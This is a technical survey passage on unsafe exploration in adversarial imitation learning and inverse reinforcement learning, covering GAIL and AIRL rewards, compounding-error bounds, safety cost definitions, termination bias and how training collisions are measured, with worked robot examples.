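# Unsafe exploration in adversarial imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning

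## What adversarial imitation learning does, and what counts as unsafe

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that teach a system to act from examples. A policy, the program that picks actions, acts in an environment while a separate neural network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from recordings of an expert. The policy earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. These methods grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or near-optimal. Researchers apply both mainly to control problems such as walking, driving and handling objects, where demonstrating good behaviour is often easier than writing a reward function for it. Because the policy learns by acting, it can do things that no expert would do, and some of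 them cause damage. Safe exploration is the problem of learning without causing such damage.

A small wheeled robot must cross a room, past several crates, to reach a charging dock. Its state s is its current position, heading and speed, and its action a is a pair of wheel speeds. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the physics of the room determines the next state. An episode lasts T steps, the horizon. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone supplies a reward function r(s,a) that scores every step, and the policy learns to maximise the expected total. In imitation learning, the learner isn't given r. Its only information about the task is the demonstrations, a log of the states and actions from twenty drives to the dock by a human operator, the expert. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes the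 two methods by their feedback, which is an evaluation of the learner's behaviour in reinforcement learning and the discrepancy between its behaviour and the expert's in imitation learning.

### Copying actions, and how small errors grow

The simplest way to use the log is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy as a classifier that predicts the operator's action from the state. The robot does not move during training. When it later drives itself, one slightly wrong turn takes it close to a crate, where the log has no examples because the operator drove down the middle of the gaps. The policy's next prediction is likely to be worse, and so is the one after it.

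Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the standard bound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the cloned policy errs with probability ε on the states that the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1, its total cost over T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) briefly explains why. The first error falls at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and a learner that never recovers loses every step from t onward. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the average loss is about 4.9 steps in a 100-step episode and about 18.8 in a 200-step episode, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss.

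This quadratic growth is a worst case, and it would not occur in a room where mistakes are easy to correct. In DAgger, the remedy that Ross and colleagues propose, the robot drives, the operator labels the states it reached with the action he would have taken, and the policy is retrained on all the labels collected so far. The excess cost then grows roughly as uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a wrong turn is easy to correct, u is small, but if it sends the robot down a staircase, u can be as large as T, which makes the growth quadratic again.

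Whether the shortfall grows quadratically with the horizon also depends on the cloning method. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reanalysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the negative log-probability that the policy gives to the expert's action. They assume a deterministic expert that the policy class can represent, and a single policy shared across all time steps. Under those conditions, the shortfall grows only linearly with the horizon when every step carries reward, and does not grow when the total reward stays within a fixed range. The growth is quadratic again if each time step has a separate policy, and it can be quadratic if the expert randomises. In their experiments on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the shortfall stayed flat or shrank slightly as episodes lengthened.

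This matters for safety because cloning trains a policy without running the robot. Anything that weakens the case against cloning therefore also weakens the case for letting a partly trained policy control the robot. Still, Foster and colleagues expect interactive methods to have real advantages in practice that the theory's assumptions are too coarse to capture.

### Why the learner has to act

The argument for letting the learner act is clearest in CLIFF, a toy problem from *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), in which one wrong action drops the learner into a state it never leaves. Suppose the learner takes that action at the first step with probability p. An offline method, which compares actions only at states from the expert's log, counts a discrepancy at just one of the T steps, so the average discrepancy is about p/T. A method that compares whole rollouts,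 the trajectories the learner itself produces, also counts the T−1 later steps, which the learner spends in a state the expert never visited, so the average is about p. If both methods stop when the average discrepancy falls to ε, the offline method can leave p as high as εT, for a loss of εT², while the rollout method leaves p at ε, for a loss of εT.

Swamy and colleagues prove that each of these two growth rates holds for every algorithm in its class, and GAIL belongs to the rollout class. But the rollout method does better in this example only because the learner has gone over the edge and stayed at the bottom long enough for the discriminator to detect it.

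Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, reach a matching result for infinite episodes with a discount factor γ, where the effective horizon is 1/(1−γ). Their bound for cloning grows with the square of this horizon, while their bound for GAIL grows linearly. When γ is 0.99, those factors are 10,000 and 100. The bounds are only roughly comparable, because ε measures a different error in each and the GAIL bound holds only if training has optimised the objective well. Xu and colleagues state that they do not claim GAIL is better overall. All of these bounds apply to the final policy, and none limits what the robot hits during training.

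### Matching what the expert visits

Classic IRL also lets the learner act, at a high price. It proposes a reward function, runs a complete round of reinforcement learning to find the best policy for it, compares that policy with the demonstrations, revises the reward and starts again. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, showed that one can skip the intermediate reward. They proved that IRL followed by reinforcement learning amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The occupancy measure is

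ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π),

the discounted frequency with which policy π visits each state-action pair. For the robot it is a heat map of the room that also records which way the wheels were turning. The expected total of any reward is the sum of ρ_π(s,a)·r(s,a) over all pairs, so two policies with equal occupancy measures earn the same under every reward function, including the one in the operator's head that nobody wrote down.

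Exact matching is useless in a large room. Twenty drives touch a sliver of the possible pairs, and a learner that had to match the log exactly would have to avoid everything else, because the data are missing and not because the places are dangerous. GAIL therefore penalises mismatch smoothly, through the game

min over π, max over D: E_π[log(1 − D(s,a))] + E_E[log D(s,a)] − λH(π).

D(s,a) is the discriminator's probability that a pair came from the expert. E_π averages over the learner's pairs, and E_E averages over the expert's. Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that the pair came from the learner, so the logarithms are swapped in their version. With the best possible discriminator, the first two terms equal, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a distance-like quantity that is zero only when the measures are identical.

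H(π) is the policy's entropy, the expected discounted sum of −log π(a|s). It is large when the policy spreads its choices over many actions, and the weight λ sets how much the objective favours this. The policy explores even when λ is zero, because its actions are still random. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on all their tasks except Reacher, a simulated arm, where 0.001 helped slightly. They write that the method "explores randomly" to find out which actions bring its occupancy measure closer to the expert's.

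### One iteration of training

Training starts with a policy whose network weights are random, then repeats a short cycle.

The robot first runs a batch of episodes with the current policy and records every state and action. This is the only step in which it acts in the world, so any damage happens here.

The discriminator then takes a gradient step to better distinguish the new rollouts from the operator's drives. Its ideal output D for each pair is ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure. D is 0.75 for a pair the operator visits three times as often as the robot, 0 for a pair only the robot visits, and 0.5 everywhere when the two occupancy measures are equal.

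The original GAIL then converts the output of D into a reward, −log(1 − D). The pair with D at 0.75 earns about 1.39, and a pair that only the robot visits earns 0. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared several conversions in a study of more than 500,000 trained agents. The −log(1 − D) reward worked best with human demonstrations, while log D − log(1 − D) worked best with demonstrations from another trained policy. The choice also matters when episodes can end early, because a reward that is always negative encourages the agent to end them.

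Last, the algorithm updates the policy to increase total reward. Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which keeps the new policy statistically close to the old one. This limit guards against noise in the gradient estimate, but it applies equally to a small change that shifts the robot's path towards open floor and one that shifts it towards a crate.

The cycle repeats many times, each time starting with the new policy. On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL needed few demonstrations, and on the harder ones it nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. Demonstrations spare the designer from writing a reward, but GAIL still used about as much environment interaction as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true reward.

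### AIRL and its reward

The GAIL discriminator is no use as a lasting reward function, because at the end of successful training it gives 0.5 to everything. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the same training cycle and build the discriminator so that a reward can survive it:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)).

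The network learns f, and the policy's own action probability goes into the formula as a known number. Since 1 − D = π(a|s) / (exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s)), the denominators cancel in the ratio D/(1 − D), which leaves exp(f)/π. Taking logarithms gives the AIRL reward:

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

Summed over an episode, the first part is the learned reward, and the second averages to the policy's entropy. AIRL's reward therefore includes a built-in bonus for randomness, which is optional in GAIL.

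At the optimum, D is 0.5 everywhere, so exp(f) equals the expert's action probability and f is the expert's advantage function, which measures how much better each action is than the expert's average from that state. The advantage function describes how to act in this room, with these crates. To recover the goal itself, Fu and colleagues split f into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where s′ is the next state. If the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, g recovers that reward up to a constant.

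They tested the split on a point that must reach a goal in a small maze whose walls move between training and testing. Only AIRL with a state-only g reached the goal consistently. On a four-legged simulated robot with two disabled legs, a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for a policy carried over from GAIL and 315.5 for one trained on the true reward. On benchmarks without such a change, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally. To use the transferred reward, the learner has to train a new policy in the changed environment, which requires more rollouts there.

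### Costs, budgets and four meanings of "safe"

Amodei, Olah and colleagues named safe exploration as a research problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), published the same year as GAIL. Fu and colleagues cite that paper for a different problem, that a naively written reward can produce behaviour nobody intended. Learning the reward from an expert is one way to address that problem, but it does not address unsafe exploration. D measures resemblance to the expert and does not measure harm separately, so a collision can receive the same low score as a harmless detour the expert never took.

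The usual way to add one is a constrained decision problem. Besides the reward it has a cost c(s,a), say 1 for every step in which the robot touches a crate and 0 otherwise, and a budget d:

maximise E_π[Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t)] subject to E_π[Σ_t γ^t c(s_t,a_t)] ≤ d.

An imitation learner has no reward r, so it instead minimises the divergence between its occupancy measure and the expert's. Expected cost, like expected reward, depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure. A learner that perfectly matched an expert who stays within the cost budget would therefore also stay within it, even without a constraint. The constraint matters while the match is still poor, which is the case for most of training and, with few demonstrations, often for the finished policy too.

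The strictest meaning of "safe" is that no violation ever happens. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses this as a requirement that total cost stay below a threshold with probability 1. If the threshold is zero, no contact is allowed. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the requirement to training itself. It also covers versions that forbid a set of states or cap the cost of each step, the kind of rule that a barrier function can enforce. *Saute RL* (2022), whose test tasks include a robot that must reach a goal around an unsafe region, aims to meet the probability-1 standard with its final policy. A robot that starts out knowing nothing about crates cannot meet that standard during training, because it may have to hit one to learn that it should avoid them.

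A weaker requirement, used in the formula above, is that violations be few in expectation. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most methods for constrained decision problems work with cumulative cost. Policies with the same expected cost can behave very differently. Suppose one policy brushes a crate for a single step in 10 of every 100 episodes, while another avoids the crates in 99 episodes but scrapes along one for ten steps in the remaining episode. Both have an expected cost of 0.1 per episode.

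A third meaning of safety is that severe outcomes are rare, and it separates these two policies. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean cost over the worst fraction of episodes. Over the worst 1%, it is 1 for the brushing policy and 10 for the grinding policy. A limit on the probability of any contact instead favors the grinding policy, which makes contact in 1% of episodes, compared with 10% for the brushing policy. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a limit of this kind, which requires the policy to stay in a safe set for the whole horizon with probability at least 1−δ. It notes that a suitably chosen expected-cost constraint can imply this limit but that the two are not equivalent. If any contact costs at least 1, an expected cost below δ keeps the probability of contact below δ. But a probability of contact below δ does not guarantee an expected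 cost below δ, since the grinding policy makes contact in only 1% of episodes and has an expected cost of 0.1.

The fourth meaning is that the finished policy is safe. Any of the other three standards can apply either to the policy that training produces or to every policy that controls the robot during training. A constrained decision problem restricts only its solution, so an algorithm can solve it even after trying many policies that exceed the budget.

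### Measuring the two records

The cost rate is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of environment steps. *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning With Pixel Observations* (2023) reports it as cost regret, alongside the cost of the policy in evaluation. The final collision rate is the share of test episodes in which the finished policy hits something. Here are two imaginary learners, each trained for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, with a cost of 1 per collision.

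| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions in episodes 1–500 | 300 | 5 |
| Collisions in episodes 501–800 | 60 | 3 |
| Collisions in episodes 801–1,000 | 0 | 2 |
| Cost rate over training | 0.0036 | 0.0001 |
| Collisions in 100 test episodes | 0 | 1 |

A paper that reported only the last row would rank learner A first because its final score is perfect, even though it had 36 times as many collisions during training. That may be acceptable in a simulator, where hitting a crate does no damage. On a physical robot that breaks at the tenth collision, learner A would never reach its test. The perfect score is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a policy that collides in 3% of episodes has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 100 episodes without a collision.

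The cost rate can also mislead. Another thousand episodes without a collision would halve A's rate, but the total would still be 360 collisions, so the total should be reported alongside the rate. Ending episodes at the first violation also distorts the rate, because a robot that drives straight into the nearest crate then incurs a cost of only 1. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) warns that agents may learn to end episodes early in this way, which makes their costs look small. It proposes tracking the longest unbroken runs of unsafe steps at different stages of training, so that one long scrape along a crate counts as worse than the same number of unsafe steps spread out. It also criticizes existing safe reinforcement learning benchmarks for using metrics that either ignore safety during training or give only a general impression of it. Adversarial imitation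 learning began with even less attention to safety. Ho and Ermon, and Fu and colleagues, scored their methods on the return of the learned policy, in simulators where a fall only ended the episode.

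## How the training loop leads the learner into unsafe states

The robot does damage only while it collects episodes, but the rest of the training cycle determines what it tries next. In all trial-and-error learning, the policy can behave unsafely because it starts out random and has to encounter a hazard before it can learn to avoid it. Adversarial imitation adds three more causes: its reward measures resemblance to the expert instead of harm, that reward changes throughout training, and under some versions of it, crashing earns more reward than avoiding a crash.

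### A random policy on a cliff path

Suppose the robot has to cross a ledge in ten steps. At each step it has four actions, one of which takes it over the edge. The operator has demonstrated the crossing without ever falling. An untrained policy picks the four actions with equal probability, so it survives one step with probability 0.75 and the whole ledge with probability 0.75^10, about 5.6%. In a first batch of 100 episodes, it falls about 94 times before either network has had a single update. On a ledge of fifty steps, its chance of crossing would be less than one in a million.

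A learner with a hand-written reward would fall just as often at this stage. *Training and Evaluation of Deep Policies using Reinforcement Learning and Generative Models* (2022) measured this kind of damage in a robot hockey task by counting the time steps in which the blade touched the table top. The blade touched the table for many time steps during training with PPO and SAC, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, but never with the paper's own method, which trains the policy with a generative model. How much damage an inexperienced learner does therefore depends on the training method as well as the task.

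The entropy term can prolong the random phase. Choosing evenly among all four actions has an entropy of ln 4, about 1.39 per step, compared with ln 3, about 1.10, for the three safe ones. If the robot keeps acting after a fall, the entropy bonus is larger for the policy that sometimes falls. If a fall ends the episode, the policy loses the bonus for the remaining steps, so it loses more when it falls early. Even then, a policy that maximised only this bonus would fall in a third of its episodes, because it would make every possible route equally likely. Of the 88,573 routes, 59,049 reach the far end and 29,524 end in a fall.

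In practice, the entropy bonus competes with the discriminator's reward. In GAIL, the bonus had too small a weight to explain much of the unsafe exploration, but in AIRL the learned function f has to outweigh it.

Starting from a cloned policy that can already cross the ledge may not solve the problem. When Orsini and colleagues started from cloned policies, performance usually dropped quickly at the start of training, when the updates came from a discriminator and a critic (the network that estimates future reward) that both still had random weights. In most of their environments, starting from a cloned policy brought very little overall gain.

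Longer training also gives the learner more chances to fail. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) reports that GAIL can need as many as 25 million environment steps to converge on standard simulated control tasks, although replacing TRPO with PPO reduces this to about 10 million in one comparison. A robot that makes twenty decisions a second would need about two weeks of continuous operation for 25 million steps. If it fell once every 10,000 steps, it would fall 2,500 times. The paper's algorithm reuses stored experience and cuts the number of steps by an average factor of 10, which would also cut the falls by that factor if the rate of falling stayed the same.

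### Hazards the discriminator has not yet seen

Before training, a discriminator's output carries no information about which transitions are better. If that output, D, is 0.5 everywhere, the GAIL reward −ln(1 − D) is 0.69 whether the learner steps along a ledge or off it, so the reward does not push the first policy update away from the edge.

Of the 100 episodes in the first batch, about 25 end in a fall at the first step and only about two at the tenth, because few episodes get that far. The discriminator therefore has plenty of data for lowering the fatal action's score at the first step, but almost none for lowering it at the tenth. As the policy learns to survive the early steps, more episodes reach the later ones, where the fatal action may still have a score close to its starting value. A discriminator might generalise from the first step to the tenth if it receives a camera image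 of the edge, but the robot's coordinates alone give it less information to generalise from.

The ideal discriminator's value at a state-action pair is ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), which is 0/0 if neither the expert nor the learner has visited that pair. The training objective does not constrain D there, so its value depends on the network's initial weights and on how the network extrapolates from other data.

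A discriminator can assign high rewards to hazards when it extrapolates beyond its training data. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, warns that a discriminator often becomes overconfident early in training and can then score poor transitions close to 1, which causes reward spikes and unstable updates. Under the GAIL reward, a score of 0.99 gives a reward of 4.6, nearly seven times the starting value, and a score of 0.999 gives 6.9. Errors this large are most plausible for transitions absent from the learner's data, because training on a batch that contained them would lower their scores. The learner would therefore have to enter the hazard to correct the error.

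Overconfidence can also have the opposite effect. Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues point out in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* that when the policy is very different from the expert, the discriminator can confidently tell them apart and give the learner a tiny, uninformative reward. On the ledge, a fall and a clumsy but safe step would both receive almost no reward. This slows training, so the robot keeps falling for longer.

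The adversarial reward has also been described as a mechanism for exploration. With an ideal discriminator, the GAIL reward equals ln(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π), which is highest for state-action pairs that the learner visits less often than the expert. This draws the learner towards the expert's route, which helps to explain why GAIL can learn from as few as 200 expert pairs. But where expert data are sparse, the reward is less reliable and can lead the learner away from the intended behaviour.

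Wang and colleagues multiply the reward by an estimate of how familiar a state-action pair is. They train one network on the expert's data to reproduce the outputs of a second network, whose weights are random and fixed. If the first network does this poorly for a pair, the pair is probably unlike anything the expert did, and the multiplier is close to zero. Unfamiliar pairs therefore get a low reward even before the learner tries them, which an ordinary discriminator does not guarantee. The multiplier also removes the reward for safe behaviour that the expert never showed. When Wang and colleagues used the familiarity score alone as the reward, it worked poorly with sparse expert data.

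Learners outside adversarial learning can also need to experience hazards. *Learn With Imagination* (2023), which studies reinforcement learning with safety constraints, notes that removing violations from training makes learning harder because the learner depends on trial and error. Its method instead computes an imaginary cost for the unsafe action the robot would have taken, but this requires already having a measure of danger.

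In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) show that a learner that rarely encounters a hazard in training can fail when deployed. In their navigation task, training episodes started in the lower left corner of a square, near the goal, and a trap lay in the upper right. A simulated user labelled transitions as good, unsafe or neutral. Two baseline learners could ask only about transitions they had made, and they rarely went near the trap. The reward they learned wrongly implied that it was good to continue up and to the right, past the goal. When test episodes started in the upper right corner, the deployed agents failed 75% of the time. The experiment deliberately placed the trap where the baselines seldom went, so this figure is weak evidence of how often such failures happen elsewhere. But the result does show that a learner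 can have a clean training record because it never encountered the danger, and such a record is no evidence that the finished policy is safe.

A reinforcement learner whose reward penalizes hazards gets a clear signal when it meets one. *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots* (2020) counted a robot's collisions during training with and without a penalty for violating safety constraints. The penalty greatly reduced collisions for every policy design, and training with it reached a reward of +100 by 12,000 steps, compared with up to 20,000 without it. The standard adversarial loop has no such penalty. A collision affects the reward only through the discriminator, which has to learn that the expert does not collide.

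### Unlike the expert, but not necessarily dangerous

Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016), in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, separate the discriminator's output into two comparisons. Written with D as the probability that a pair came from the expert, their result is

D/(1 − D) = [π_E(a|s) / π(a|s)] · [p_E(s) / p_π(s)],

where π_E is the expert's policy, and p_E(s) and p_π(s) are how likely the expert and the learner are to be in state s. The first ratio compares their choices of action in a state, and the second compares how often they get there. If the expert reaches a state twice as often as the learner but chooses the action half as often, the ratios cancel and D is 0.5. Neither ratio contains any information about damage.

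Once the robot has hit a crate and has also taken a harmless route along the wall, the ideal discriminator D is 0 for both, because the operator did neither. A careful operator also stays away from crates, so the demonstrations don't show what happens close to one. Safer demonstrations therefore contain less information about where driving becomes unsafe.

Every method that learns only from good demonstrations lacks data on the unsafe states that demonstrators avoid. In adversarial imitation, the learner also acts in such states during training, and the discriminator has to score what it does there.

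The choice of reward affects how strongly the objective discourages behaviour the expert never showed. Orsini and colleagues explain that, with an optimal discriminator and episodes of equal length, −ln(1 − D) minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric. Spending 1% of the time against a crate therefore counts the same as omitting a stretch of the route where the operator spent 1% of the time. The AIRL reward minimises a Kullback–Leibler divergence that gives much more weight to behaviour the expert never shows. With a perfect discriminator, visiting even one such state incurs an infinite penalty. AIRL is not necessarily more cautious, though, because the penalty applies equally to the route along the wall, and a newly initialised discriminator is far from perfect.

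Some methods deliberately treat behaviour unlike the expert's as unsafe. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, have no labels for safe and unsafe states, so they assume that all expert data are safe and all learner data unsafe. They call this a simplification and warn that it can suppress safe behaviour when the expert demonstrates only a few of the valid strategies. For safety during training, mistaking safe behaviour for unsafe is usually better than the reverse, but it still keeps the robot from using safe routes, including some that it might need when a crate blocks the demonstrated one.

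### A reward that keeps changing

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for stepping off a ledge stays the same throughout training, but in adversarial imitation it depends on the learner's recent behavior. The discriminator trains on data from a changing policy, so it has to keep adapting. Baram and colleagues call this the changing distribution problem.

If the operator takes a particular step close to the edge 1% of the time and the robot takes it 3% of the time, the ideal D is 0.25 and the GAIL reward is 0.29. Because the reward is low, the robot learns to avoid the step, until it takes it only 0.1% of the time. The ideal D is then 0.91 and the reward is 2.40, more than eight times as high. The next updates push the robot back towards the edge, and if they overshoot, it spends more time there than the operator did.

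Behaviour that the expert never showed can return for a different reason. As long as the robot still falls occasionally, the ideal score for falling stays at 0. Once it stops falling, new batches contain no falls, and the ideal score becomes undefined again. The discriminator's score at the edge can then drift upwards as its weights change to fit other data. If the score rises far enough, training favours returning to the edge.

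Keeping old data helps with both problems. Orsini and colleagues found that drawing the learner's examples from the largest possible store of past experience worked best. With such a store, the 94 falls from the first batch remain in the discriminator's training data. After another 10,000 episodes without a fall, they would make up less than 1% of the stored episodes, but the ideal score for falling would still be 0. The score for an occasional step near the edge would also vary less, because the average over all past policies changes more slowly than the current policy.

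The drawback is that the discriminator then compares the expert with a mixture of old policies instead of with the current one. Kostrikov and colleagues give a correction that weights each stored example by how likely the current policy is to produce it. They left it out of their algorithm because the weights are hard to estimate and could make the updates noisy. They report that training worked well without them.

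Another way to steady the reward is to regularise the discriminator, which limits how closely it can fit its data. Orsini and colleagues compared seven regularisation methods. Spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the network's output can change between similar inputs, worked best overall. A gradient penalty, which has a similar purpose, did slightly worse, as did dropout and weight decay. Regularisation made little or no difference on the four easiest tasks, but it helped on harder tasks and with human demonstrations. Without explicit regularisation, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. These comparisons all measured the policy's return, so they do not show whether regularisation reduces falls.

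Regularising the discriminator may not always make exploration safer. Suppose a regularised discriminator receives only the robot's position, its raw output, ln D − ln(1 − D), can change by at most 1 per metre, and the reward is −ln(1 − D). On the operator's path, D is 0.5 and the robot earns 0.69 per step. At a crate 20 centimetres from the path, D is at least 0.45, so driving into the crate still earns at least 0.60 per step. On a harmless detour three metres away, D can fall to 0.05, which earns only 0.05 per step. The smoothness that steadies the reward also limits how much it can differ between passing a crate and hitting it. Giving the discriminator another input that changes sharply on contact, such as a bumper signal, would reduce this problem.

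Unstable training also complicates adding protection from outside the loop. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) adds a safety layer to the policy. It lists unstable training among the drawbacks its method inherits from adversarial imitation, and warns that the layer's added complexity can make the instability worse.

### When crashing earns more than surviving

In many simulators, a fall ends the episode. Whether this raises or lowers the learner's total reward depends on the sign of the reward at each step. Suppose D is 0.2 at every step, which is typical early in training, when the discriminator can easily recognise the learner. The table gives the total undiscounted reward for crashing at step 10 and for surviving 100 steps.

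| Reward | Per step at D = 0.2 | Crash at step 10 | Survive 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln D | −1.61 | −16.1 | −161 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D), as in AIRL | −1.39 | −13.9 | −139 |
| −ln(1 − D), as in GAIL | +0.22 | +2.2 | +22 |

With the reward ln D, crashing gives the robot a much higher return than staying on the ledge, even though staying would resemble the expert's behavior at least as closely. The AIRL reward has the same defect whenever D is below 0.5. With −ln(1 − D), the robot gets a higher return by keeping the episode going. That is useful on a ledge but harmful when the expert is trying to finish a task, because driving in circles beside the charging dock gets more reward than docking.

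Kostrikov and colleagues traced the bias to an implicit convention in most earlier algorithms, which gave the learner a reward of 0 for every step remaining after an episode ended. This makes ending an episode early attractive if the rewards for continuing are negative and unattractive if they are positive, regardless of what the expert did.

A small example shows how positive rewards can favor looping. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the learner goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. For this looping policy, the ideal discriminator output D is 0.5 for the move from state 1 to state 2 and 2/3 for the move to the goal, so the GAIL rewards are 0.69 and 1.10. The move back earns 0 because the expert never makes it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the total reward is 1.78 for the direct route and 2.44 for the loop. The direct route would be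 better only if the reward for moving from state 1 to state 2 were below about 0.02.

Their correction is to let the discriminator score what happens after the end. When an episode terminates, the learner enters an absorbing state, an artificial state that it never leaves. They add one number to every state to mark whether it is absorbing, and put absorbing transitions into both the expert's data and the learner's. The value of the last real step then includes the learned reward for all the time that follows:

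R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + Σ_{t>T} γ^(t−T) r(s_a, ·),

where s_a is the absorbing state. Suppose the expert never falls and the discriminator gives the absorbing state a score of 0.05. With the ln D reward, each step there costs 3.0. A crash at step 10 of a 100-step episode now totals −286 instead of −16, and surviving at −161 is the better choice. In the docking task, the expert's episodes do end, so the absorbing state looks expert-like and finishing early no longer means giving up reward.

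The absorbing state does not record how the episode ended. Kostrikov and colleagues set all its values to zero except the marker, so a robot that docks and one that wrecks itself end up in the same state. The discriminator can still penalise the final real transition, and it can detect that the learner arrives too early. If the expert docks at step 40 of 100 and the robot always crashes at step 5, the expert spends 60 steps in the absorbing state and the robot 95, which lowers the ideal score for that state to 0.39. However, the score depends on how often the robot crashes, so a rare crash barely changes it.

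Experiments confirm that the bias can account for much of the performance that researchers might attribute to imitation. Kostrikov and colleagues ran GAIL on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5. The learner received a constant positive reward and no information from the demonstrations, yet it reached about a third of the expert's return and outperformed behaviour cloning. On two tasks with a simulated robot arm, where the aim was to finish quickly, the same reward formula failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. With the absorbing states and the rest of their algorithm added, the arm learned quickly.

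Orsini and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. In five of their ten tasks, an episode could end early, for example when the robot fell or dropped a pen. On these tasks, −ln(1 − D) performed much better than the other rewards, but this advantage disappeared when absorbing states were added. The researchers attribute the advantage largely to the bias and not to actual imitation.

*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas without this correction. The results below are for GAIL with PPO and five demonstrations, scaled so that 1 is roughly the expert's level. Episodes in the first four tasks can end early after a fall or similar failure, while HalfCheetah and Reacher have fixed-length episodes.

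| Reward | Ant | BipedalWalker | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln D | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| ln D − ln(1 − D) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| −ln(1 − D) | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| D | 1.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| e^D | −0.01 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 1.11 | 0.91 |

The ln D reward fails on every task that can end early and works on both tasks that cannot, as expected from the termination argument. But positive rewards can fail too. The reward e^D, which always lies between 1 and 2.7, fails on Ant and does poorly on Hopper and Walker2d. Wang suspects that giving a reward of at least 1 to even the least convincing behaviour disrupts early learning. The learning algorithm also matters, since the AIRL reward succeeded on BipedalWalker when TD3 replaced PPO.

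Wang concludes that a bias towards ending episodes is much more common than a bias towards prolonging them, and presents this as partly contradicting Kostrikov and colleagues. The choice of tasks can explain most of the disagreement. In four of the six tasks, episodes can end early and staying upright is part of success, so a reward for survival can only help. In the other two, the learner cannot change the episode's length. None of the six resembles the robot-arm tasks, in which the expert finishes quickly and a reward for survival does harm.

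A reward that favours survival protects the robot only from events that end the episode. If the simulator lets the robot scrape along a crate and continue, each scraping step at D = 0.2 still adds 0.22 to the return. Whether the learner avoids damage then depends on the simulator's termination rule, which designers may have chosen for speed or convenience.

Designers of ordinary reinforcement learning tasks can make the same mistake by setting too large a penalty for each step, but they choose the sign of the reward for a task they know. In adversarial imitation, the reward formula fixes the sign or the early bias before training starts, usually without regard to how much harm a crash would do.

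### How rarely experiments count the damage

Very few experiments in adversarial imitation record safety violations during training. Vishwakarma and colleagues did so while training a simulated car to reach a goal in a maze whose walls changed position. They plotted the cost rate over training for standard algorithms and for versions whose discriminator acts as a barrier function. GAIL failed to imitate the expert and accumulated many violations. The cost rate fell during training in the versions with a barrier function. They also plotted total collisions for one of these versions, and the total kept rising.

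These curves compare complete algorithms, so they don't show how many of GAIL's collisions came from its random start, from hazards the discriminator had not yet seen, or from changes in the reward. An experimenter could log each collision with the discriminator's score just before it. A high score would suggest a mistaken reward, and a low one would suggest exploration noise or a policy that had not yet adapted to the discriminator's latest rewards. Repeating the training with a fixed reward, or with a cloned starting policy, would help isolate the other causes.

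There is even less evidence from physical robots. Vishwakarma and colleagues trained their policies in simulation and ran only the finished ones on a real car, so their hardware results measure safety at deployment rather than during training. The same is true of most published collision figures for adversarial imitation.

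## Reducing real-world exploration: expert data, resets, simulators and offline training

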